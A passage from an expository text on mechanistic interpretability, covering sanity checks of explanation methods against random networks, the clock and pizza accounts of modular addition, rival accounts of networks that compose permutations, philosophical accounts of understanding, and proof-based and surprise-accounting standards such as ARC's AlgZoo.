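Tests on real networks exposed problems in several theories of deep learning. Interpretability researchers instead make claims about one trained network, which anyone with its weights can check. These checks are useful against the Rorschach critique only if wrong explanations would probably fail them. To find out whether wrong explanations do fail, researchers have tried their methods on systems they already understand and on networks that have learned nothing.

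### A microprocessor that engineers fully understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand this processor at every level, from single transistors through logic gates and adders to program instructions. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run video games. In this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and break any of them, which no one can do with the neurons of a human brain. Kording and Lillicrap later argued that a complete description of a network is not an understanding of it.

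They simulated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In one test, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference.

Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because each transistor helps with some simple function, such as adding binary digits, that isn't specific to any one game. Suppose the wire that carries a 1 to the next column of a sum breaks. A program that adds 2 and 5 still works, because 010 + 101 = 111 involves no carrying, but a program that adds 3 and 5 fails. Someone who tried only these two programs might conclude that the wire is for adding 3 and 5. The experiment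 gives sound causal evidence that the second program needs the wire, but it doesn't show what the wire does.

The other methods also gave results that looked like discoveries. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly related to pixel brightness. Granger causality, which measures whether one signal's past helps to predict another, correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the processor collects results. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that condenses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns found some that followed the processor's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory.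 These signals are real, but knowing only them would give someone little idea of how the processor carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording also chose to use six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results.

The methods might have done better under easier conditions. Starting up a game uses only part of what a processor can do, and Jonas and Kording thought that breaking transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions were running. They also thought that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. Interpretability researchers have both advantages when they study a network trained only to add, but searching for a known mechanism helps only if the network uses a mechanism that someone has already thought of.

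### Explanations of images that survive random weights

Researchers usually have no blueprint of a trained network to check an explanation against, but they can test the method that produced it on a control, a case where the method should find nothing if it works as claimed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for methods that highlight the parts of a picture that matter to an image classifier. The simplest of these methods uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's score.

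Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A randomised classifier no longer recognises anything, so a map of what it has learned ought to change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the score back through the ReLU units, gave the same picture however many layers were random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

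Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any network. People had found the maps convincing because they highlighted the object in the picture, which an outline would also do.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input. Their maps still looked like a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised much of the network. A picture with four pixels shows why. Suppose the pixels have the values 0, 5, 5 and 0, and the network is a weighted sum with weights 2, 1, −1 and 3. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives the map 0, 5, −5, 0. With the random weights −1, −2, 1 and 0.5, the map is 0, −10, 5, 0. Both maps highlight the two middle pixels, because the other two pixels are zero and stay zero whatever the weights are. The maps differ only in the signs and sizes of their values, which a viewer looking for the shape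 of a bird would miss.

Failing such a control does not always show that a method is bad either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. A control can only identify a bad method if right and wrong explanations would look different on the chosen data. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map and an outline may highlight the same pixels. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network had to name, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It passed this version of the test and did as well as the plain gradient.

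### Readable features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how readable their features are. A language model writes a short description of each feature from examples of text that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. A high score on these predictions means the description is accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added a control to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights drawn to match the average and spread of the original weights. In another comparison, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word of the input with fresh random noise.

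They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. The method separated trained from random networks better in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks also found a clear difference between the two.

The text itself probably explains much of this. The word "balloon" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, and random weights always turn that list into the same new list. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "balloon" in a network that has learned nothing. The description "the word balloon" will be accurate, but it describes the text and gives no information about what training did.

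Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activate a feature. A feature that responds only to "balloon" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "balloon", "clown", "party" and "cake" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average readability score cannot show that autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, but given the difference in entropy, they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

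In a 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They started with artificial data made by combining known features, about 20 at a time, from a set of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the most common features.

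An autoencoder can reproduce the data with the wrong features because it has so many directions to choose from. If 100 arrows point in random directions on a sheet of paper, one will usually lie within a few degrees of any given direction. Earlier tests on artificial data had given better results, but they typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while this test used 32 times as many.

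For real data, Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma 2, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. In one of their controls, each feature started in a random direction and training could adjust it only slightly. The table compares this control with ordinary autoencoders, and higher is better on every measure.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Features kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
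| Variation in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure uses causal interventions. For example, researchers change features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then check that it still says people in Paris speak French. The control does as well as an ordinary autoencoder on this measure. This is more troubling than its readable descriptions, because interpretability researchers rely on interventions to expose wrong explanations.

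However, "near random" features can still change more in training than the name suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, but such a feature can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction. That is high, because two unrelated directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58. So the learned directions matter, though less than people had assumed from the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, and leave open whether the method itself can work.

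### The clock and the pizza

Controls can show that a method finds patterns everywhere, but they help less when two explanations both describe something real in a network and conflict over how it works. The best-studied case began with the 2023 finding that a small transformer adds numbers by rotating them around a circle.

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles. Some of these then added by rotation, a method Zhong and colleagues call the clock, but others found the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and worked out the answer from its direction.

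On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint between 0 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The pair 6 and 10 adds up to 16, which is also 4 on a clock, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum on the clock have midpoints on one line through the centre. A network can therefore divide the disc into slices, with two opposite slices for each answer. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because of these slices.

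The two methods score a possible answer c with different formulas:

clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here k is the frequency of the circle and p is the number of possible answers. The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For the correct answer, the clock always scores 1, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

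| Pair on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which belongs to no slice. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is also the centre, although they add to 2 modulo 12 and the first pair adds to 4. A network that uses the pizza method on a single circle therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs.

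Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. The score of the correct answer hardly depended on the distance between the inputs in a network with ordinary attention, but it depended strongly on that distance in a network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and the errors came at particular distances, as expected if it used the pizza method. With three circles, which have different weak points, it got 91.4% right.

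On each of the second network's main circles, the clock formula, which was wrong for this network, accounted for about 75% of the variation in the scores, compared with 99% for the pizza formula. A researcher who knew only about the clock might have accepted 75% as a good match with some noise. Finding circles and a few strong frequencies would not have helped distinguish the two methods, because both use them.

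Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention and found that networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as it increased. The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute. This difference would explain why networks with stronger attention learned the clock. But only about a third of the one-layer networks used clean circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these in detail to later work.

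Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. In one pizza network that adds modulo 59, some units with frequency 15 respond to numbers about 4 apart, because 59/15 is 3.93. Such a unit gives roughly the remainder after division by 4. Units with other frequencies give other rough remainders, and together these identify one answer. The Chinese remainder theorem describes how this works with exact remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.

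If this is right, the clock and pizza explanations conflict only as accounts of the detailed steps. The abstract account describes what all these networks have in common, but we still need to know whether a network is a clock or a pizza to predict whether it will have trouble with opposite numbers.

### Three accounts of how a network combines shuffles

A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as one of those 120. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, describes it as completing a 120-by-120 table of these combinations. The network is trained on 40% of the entries and tested on the other 8,640. The test combines familiar shuffles in new pairs, so the network has to learn the rule for combining them.

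*A Toy Model of Universality* explained such networks through representation theory, which replaces each shuffle with a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network stores matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and selects the answer whose matrix matches the product. In one network trained on five cards, two such representations accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the input weights and almost all of it in the output weights, but only 59% of the variation in the final scores.

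*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that most hidden units took only a few distinct values, and that all the shuffles that gave a unit the same value had something in common, such as where they put a certain card. Mathematicians call these sets of shuffles cosets. On this account, the network computes a series of simple facts about the combined shuffle and never multiplies matrices.

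One question might be whether the combined shuffle moves the card in slot 1 to slot 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot, and the second moves the card in some slot to slot 5. The answer is yes exactly when these two slots are the same. A hidden unit can check this by giving the five slots the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle and the opposite values for the second, then adding the two slots' values. If the slots match, the sum is 0. A ReLU unit also outputs 0 when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second unit with the signs reversed. Both units output 0 only when the slots match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final slots, and their answers determine the whole shuffle.

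The combined shuffle is odd, meaning that it takes an odd number of swaps, when exactly one of the two shuffles is odd, so determining whether it is odd is another case of exclusive or. Stander and colleagues found at least two units for this in every network they trained. In their example, two units with opposite signs compute an absolute difference, as network B does.

Both accounts fit for a mathematical reason. The five values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 add up to zero. If a unit's value depends only on where a shuffle puts one card, and its possible values add up to zero, the unit belongs to a single representation. A network that works by cosets of this kind would therefore have weights that representation theory describes almost perfectly. One would expect the 99.9% match on either account, so it is no reason to prefer one of them. Stander and colleagues ran causal experiments in support of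 their reading, but wrote that being confident about one's conclusions is "incredibly difficult" even in such a simple setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. Each of the 24 ways to shuffle four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, which moves its four corners onto one another. A matrix can describe that movement, and so can a list of which corner goes where. Shuffles of five cards likewise move five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that the units compare pairs of such points, so the matrices of the first account and the cosets of the second both describe part of what the network does.

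To test the explanations, they wrote a program that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it untrue. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying all the inputs, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get any useful guarantee.

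This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, at least for the networks where the guarantee is strong. It is weaker evidence that the earlier accounts were false, because Wu and colleagues wrote the program, and someone else might have made better use of the older explanations. Their own account also did not give a guarantee of 95% for more than half of the networks. They describe their account as a step towards unifying the earlier findings.

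### Several explanations that pass the same tests

In both disputes, researchers eventually found a test on which the explanations differed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether the usual tests are guaranteed to leave only one explanation, a property called identifiability. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that many different explanations often passed the tests.

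They found four kinds of ambiguity. The simplest is that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour. If we duplicate each hidden unit in network B and halve all the output weights, the network's outputs stay the same. If we count any output above 0.25 as a 1, we can then remove either copy of each unit and still get every answer right. Four circuits of two units therefore explain the behaviour equally well, and some pairs of these circuits have no units in common.

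A single circuit can also have several interpretations. For example, a unit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high means true. If high means false, it computes "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. Engineers can read a logic gate either way. Measuring the gate can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on what the rest of the system treats as true.

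Causal tests can also give ambiguous results. In these tests, researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network and check whether the outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could pass this test on the same network, and that one algorithm could match several different parts of the network.

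Some of these ambiguities matter more than others. Calling a gate "and" or "or" doesn't change any prediction, as long as we use the labels consistently. The four circuits are all parts of the same larger mechanism, so an explanation based on only one of them is more incomplete than false. The ambiguity matters most when two algorithms agree in every test so far but would disagree in a case nobody has tried, as networks A and B agree on 0s and 1s but not on values in between.

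### When the translation does the work

A causal test needs a map that matches a network's internal activity to the variables in an algorithm. Most researchers use linear maps, which only form weighted sums. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition of the test, known as causal abstraction, does not require linearity. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. Passing the test with such a map would therefore give no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

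A wrong explanation can look as good as a right one when every input produces different internal activity. The activity then identifies the input, so a large enough lookup table can translate it into the value of any variable. The table does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. For addition modulo 113, the table would need 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers, and could list either the sum of each pair or the colour of a balloon that someone had assigned to it.

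One reply is that ordinary scientific caution would keep anyone from accepting such a table. Researchers can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. A table that had recorded random balloon colours would fail on new pairs, much as networks that memorised random labels failed on new photographs.

But a map can pass a test on new inputs by learning to do the calculation itself. Suppose a layer stores the numbers a and b on separate circles, and the network has not yet added them. A sufficiently powerful map could extract both numbers, add them and output the right sum, even for pairs it was not trained on. The sum would then seem to be present in a layer where the network had not computed it.

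Restricting the search to linear maps solves this problem. The waves that represent the sum, such as cos(2πk(a + b)/113), require products of the coordinates of a and b. Over all pairs of numbers, the best weighted sum of the original coordinates accounts for none of the variation in such a wave. A linear map therefore can't find the waves in the layer that only stores the numbers, but it can find them once the network has combined the numbers. As a further check, the search can be repeated on a network with random weights. If a map does equally well there, it is probably computing the waves itself.

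The restriction to linear maps is itself an assumption about how networks store information. If a network represents something along a curve, as Goodfire reported for rhymes, a linear map may miss it or split it into pieces. A more flexible map could follow the curve, but it might also produce a variable that isn't in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the linear restriction, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The choice of map has to be based on independent evidence about how networks represent things.

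Preferring simple explanations helps in extreme cases, since a table with thousands of arbitrary entries is plainly worse than a short formula. It is less reliable when the explanations are similarly simple. The clock formula is shorter than the pizza formula and describes some networks correctly, but it is wrong for the network with constant attention. To find this out, Zhong and colleagues had to look at inputs for which the two formulas gave different scores, because comparing the formulas' lengths could not have shown it.

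Méloux and colleagues also mention proposals to require several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. This would have helped with the microprocessor, where tracing the connections of a transistor that one game needs shows that its function isn't specific to that game. Combining tests works best when they have different weaknesses. Few of the wrong explanations described here would predict the results of interventions on new inputs through a simple map that yields nothing when applied to a random network.

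Even then, researchers can only compare the explanations they have thought of. Méloux and colleagues could list every candidate because their networks were tiny. For the networks that combine shuffles, the third account came only after two teams studying the same task had each believed they had found the algorithm. A language model could have far more alternative explanations that nobody has proposed, and far fewer people have looked for a rival explanation of any one of its circuits.

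## What would count as understanding a trained network

Researchers who agree on the right explanation of a network can still disagree about whether having it amounts to understanding. Philosophers of science have long argued about what understanding requires, and whether a given network counts as understood depends on which of their answers one accepts.

### Four philosophical accounts

The physicist Richard Feynman thought a person could understand the equations of physics as mathematics without understanding physics. In a passage quoted in the blog post *physics by seat of pants* (2009), he cites Paul Dirac's view that a person understands an equation if they have a way of "figuring out the characteristics of its solution without actually solving it". Feynman called this kind of understanding inexact and unmathematical, but thought every physicist needed it.

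*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) developed a similar idea into a general criterion. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Which theories meet the criterion depends on the scientists' skills and can change over time. De Regt argues in a later book that physicists have valued different qualities in a theory, according to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

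This account makes the habit Charles noticed look more reasonable. A physicist who studies networks with statistical physics may do so because that mathematics lets her see consequences without calculating them. But a theory can be easy to follow and still be false, as the prime-number theory of generalisation was.

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that one can say what would have happened under different conditions. This resolves the flagpole problem that troubled the deductive view. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but the pole does not grow when its shadow lengthens towards evening. Woodward expects an explanation to hold under some range of changes, not all of them.

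Emily Sullivan argues in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) that when scientists use a network to understand something else, such as a disease, the main obstacle is weak evidence linking the network to the world rather than the network's opacity. A network that classifies skin lesions can contribute to understanding because medicine already has good evidence about how a lesion's appearance relates to cancer. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs contributes much less, because there is little independent evidence about what would connect appearance to orientation.

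Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call mechanistic interpretability a "strange science" in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its objects are artificial and mathematical, and researchers know their lowest level perfectly, yet have to study them by experiment, as naturalists study animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, but point out that a zip file doesn't usually help anyone understand the original.

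Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal computation is an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. A proposed explanation is faithful if the values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations there. An explanation of network A in terms of the difference between its inputs would fail this requirement, because it gives the right outputs for 0s and 1s but the wrong values for the hidden units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that exist in it, to describe causes step by step and to be falsifiable.

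### The four accounts applied to one network

The constant-attention network that adds modulo 59 is a good comparison because researchers know a lot about it. It uses the pizza method, which places the two numbers on a circle and finds their sum from the midpoint between them.

Someone who knows this method understands the network fairly well by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because she can tell without calculating anything that the network will have trouble with two numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and that a second circle of a different frequency will help.

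Woodward's account leads to a more mixed verdict. The pizza method correctly predicts which sums go wrong when researchers reduce the network to one circle. But it can't predict the effect of removing half the hidden units, because it doesn't explain how those units turn the midpoint into an answer. Zhong and colleagues checked what the hidden layer does by running it on every pair of numbers.

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this gap means that the explanation is not yet faithful at every step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, apply a stricter standard, under which checking every input provides no understanding of how the layer works. They filled the gap by treating the layer as infinitely wide, an approach borrowed from the theory of training.

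Each hidden unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, which depends on an angle φ. Its output weights form a wave shifted by 2φ. This doubling holds almost exactly across the units, and their angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. When the last layer adds up the units' contributions, it therefore does something close to estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each unit. Let w stand for 2πk/59, where k is the circle's frequency. With infinitely many units, the total would be

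∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side peaks at the correct answer, c = a + b. Multiplying it by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the pizza formula, apart from the constant.

The approximation needs few units. The exact area for the correct answer is 0.667. With eight evenly spaced units, the total area of the rectangles is between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the sum, and with 16 it stays within about 4% of the exact value. The trained network uses roughly a hundred units for one of its circles, though it spaces them less evenly.

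We can now answer Woodward's question about the hidden units. Removing every other unit should do little harm, because it only makes the rectangles wider. But removing the same number of units with neighbouring angles should leave some pairs of numbers with no signal from that circle.

Sullivan's account leads to the most different verdict because it concerns what people can learn about the world from a network. Anyone can check this network's sums, so its link to arithmetic is certain, but nobody learns anything new about addition from it. The lesion classifier, however, might help doctors understand a disease even if nobody could read its hidden layers. A hospital and an interpretability laboratory could therefore mean different things when they truthfully say that they do or don't understand the same network.

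### Four tests

Dirac's remark suggests that someone who understands a network should be able to predict its behaviour on new inputs with less work than running it. The complete description fails this test because using it means running the network. But a small network trained to copy a large one would pass, and people may find the copy just as hard to understand.

A good way to expose such a copy is to ask how a change to the network would affect its answers. If a researcher removes a circle from the adding network, the pizza method predicts which sums will go wrong. The copy has no part that corresponds to the circle, so it gives no prediction. The researcher has to make the prediction before the experiment, since almost any result is easy to explain afterwards.

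An explanation should also include the cases where it fails, because they can reveal parts of the mechanism that it leaves out. Yip and colleagues wanted to know why the network's overall scores were closer to the clock formula than a pure pizza network's should be, so they examined numbers half a turn apart, where the pizza method is weak. They found that the network also uses waves of twice each main frequency. When the frequency doubles, two points half a turn apart on one circle coincide, so their midpoint is no longer at the centre, and the extra waves make up for the missing signal.

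Finally, an explanation should outperform a control. One control is a network with random weights. Another, for claims about a network's accuracy, is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If analyzing the weights takes more work than sampling and gives a worse estimate, the analysis has not yet been shown to capture why the network succeeds.

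The table applies the four tests to the adding network.

| Candidate explanation | Cheaper than running the network | Predicts the effect of a change | Says where it fails | Beats a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete description | No | Yes, by running the changed network | It never fails | No, a random network has one too |
| Small network trained to copy the outputs | Yes | No | No | Only on outputs |
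| Pizza method with rectangles | Yes | Yes, for removing circles or units | Yes, for numbers half a turn apart | Yes, random weights would not double the angles |

The complete mathematical description of a trained network predicts every change exactly, without exception. So the objections to counting it as understanding are that it takes so much work to use and that the same kind of description would fit an untrained network equally well.

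### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation it takes to prove that a network performs well. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the transformers were right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues then tried to prove that the accuracy was at least some value, using as little computation as possible.

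The most obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no knowledge of how the network works. At the other extreme, an empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. A useful explanation should allow a short proof of a lower bound close to the true accuracy.

In their explanation, the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies what it attends to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4. With the inputs 50, 49, 48 and 20, about 73% of the attention goes to 50, 21% to 49, 6% to 48 and almost none to 20. The copying step then gives 50 the highest score.

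Gross and colleagues first reduced the work by using the fact that attention mixes the inputs' contributions in proportion to their weights. If the network is right when one smaller number fills the spare places, and right when another does, it is also right when both are present. For the inputs 50, 31, 45 and 20, they therefore only need to check simpler cases such as 50, 31, 31, 20 and 50, 45, 45, 20. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof has to assume the worst case.

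The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies they tried. The last column estimates how many numbers the explanation leaves open, so a lower value means the proof uses more understanding.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check only the simpler cases | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
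| Also use how attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |
| Simplify the attention step as far as possible | 31.6% | 2.1 million | 4,000 |

Checking only the simpler cases takes about four million times less calculation than running every input, and it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. With further cuts in calculation, the guarantee falls quickly. Even a guarantee of 31.6% is well above the roughly 6% accuracy the network would get by always answering 63.

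The guarantees also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number. In networks where this was more accurate, proofs of the same length generally gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

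But the guarantee also depends on the skill of the person who writes the proof. One strategy simplified the direct path from the last input to the output and guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. A better way of limiting the leftover errors raised the guarantee to 63.3% without changing the explanation of the network. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right proof technique.

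### The errors that pile up

Gross and colleagues' main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Their explanation doesn't account for small, noise-like irregularities in the weights. These do little harm in practice, partly because they tend to cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this cancellation unless someone can show why it happens.

Suppose 10,000 errors, each of size 0.01, are added together. If they all have the same sign, the total has size 100, but if each is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the total is typically about 1 in size. A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. In the trained networks that Gross and colleagues studied, attention depends on several matrices multiplied together. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on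 the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless.

They suspect that for many networks, there is no short explanation a person could follow of why the noise stays small. This could be a serious problem for larger models, where errors pass through many more layers. The networks in their main experiment had one layer of attention and no hidden ReLU units. Yip and colleagues later used the rectangle explanation in similar proofs for a layer of ReLU units. They could put a limit on the error because the relevant curve is never very steep, so a narrow rectangle stays close to it.

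Another way around the obstacle is to look for a good estimate instead of a guarantee. Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, with a similar network that finds the largest of its inputs. An estimate can treat errors as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, which gives about 1 instead of 100 in the example above. But it can be wrong if the errors are related in a way nobody noticed.

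### The standard behind AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has made such estimates its standard of explanation. Its *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton posted in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC challenges researchers who hope to fully explain language models to explain these networks first.

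According to ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its loss, or in practice its accuracy, by reasoning from its weights rather than by running it on examples. Crude estimates are easy to produce, such as guessing 10% accuracy when there are ten possible answers, so ARC grades estimates in two ways.

The easier standard compares an estimate with one obtained by random sampling using the same amount of computation. The harder one, which ARC uses to define full understanding, is surprise accounting. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. If a network gets 1,000 two-way choices right and nobody knows why, the result carries 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation should reduce this number, but any coincidence it relies on adds to the total. If the explanation depends on a certain weight being positive when it could just as well have been negative, that adds one bit.

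Some surprise will always remain, because training selected the network for its success. Picking one network out of 1,024 takes ten bits of selection, which can account for ten bits of coincidence. ARC considers a network fully understood when the remaining surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training. The amount of selection is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

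### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC discusses in detail reads two numbers, one after the other, and outputs the position of the smaller. It has two hidden ReLU units, which it updates after each number. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

A handmade version shows the method most clearly. After reading x0, its hidden units hold ReLU(x0) and ReLU(−x0). After reading x1, they hold

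h1 = ReLU(x1 − x0)

h2 = ReLU(x0 − x1)

The score for the first position is h1 − h2, and the score for the second is h2 − h1. For the inputs 3 and 5, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the first position scores 2 and the second scores −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which does hold the smaller number. Network B uses the same two hidden units for exclusive or, but it adds them to find the size of the difference, while this network subtracts them to find its sign.

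The trained network does almost the same, but its weights are less tidy. It divides the plane of possible inputs into six regions and applies a different weighted difference, a0x0 − a1x1, in each. In four regions, it is enough to know which weight is larger. In the other two, the network has to compare the numbers directly, so it works only if the weights are nearly equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048. Its mistakes therefore come from pairs of almost equal numbers, which make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all inputs, or one in 13,000. This matches the error rate ARC measured.

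The surprise totals about 40 bits. Checking the signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four parameters contributes 14 bits, and finding which weight is larger in each of four regions adds 4. The two near-equalities each have a chance of about one in 2¹¹, so together they add 22 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much selection, so it is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. The explanation also passes Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing the network by hand.

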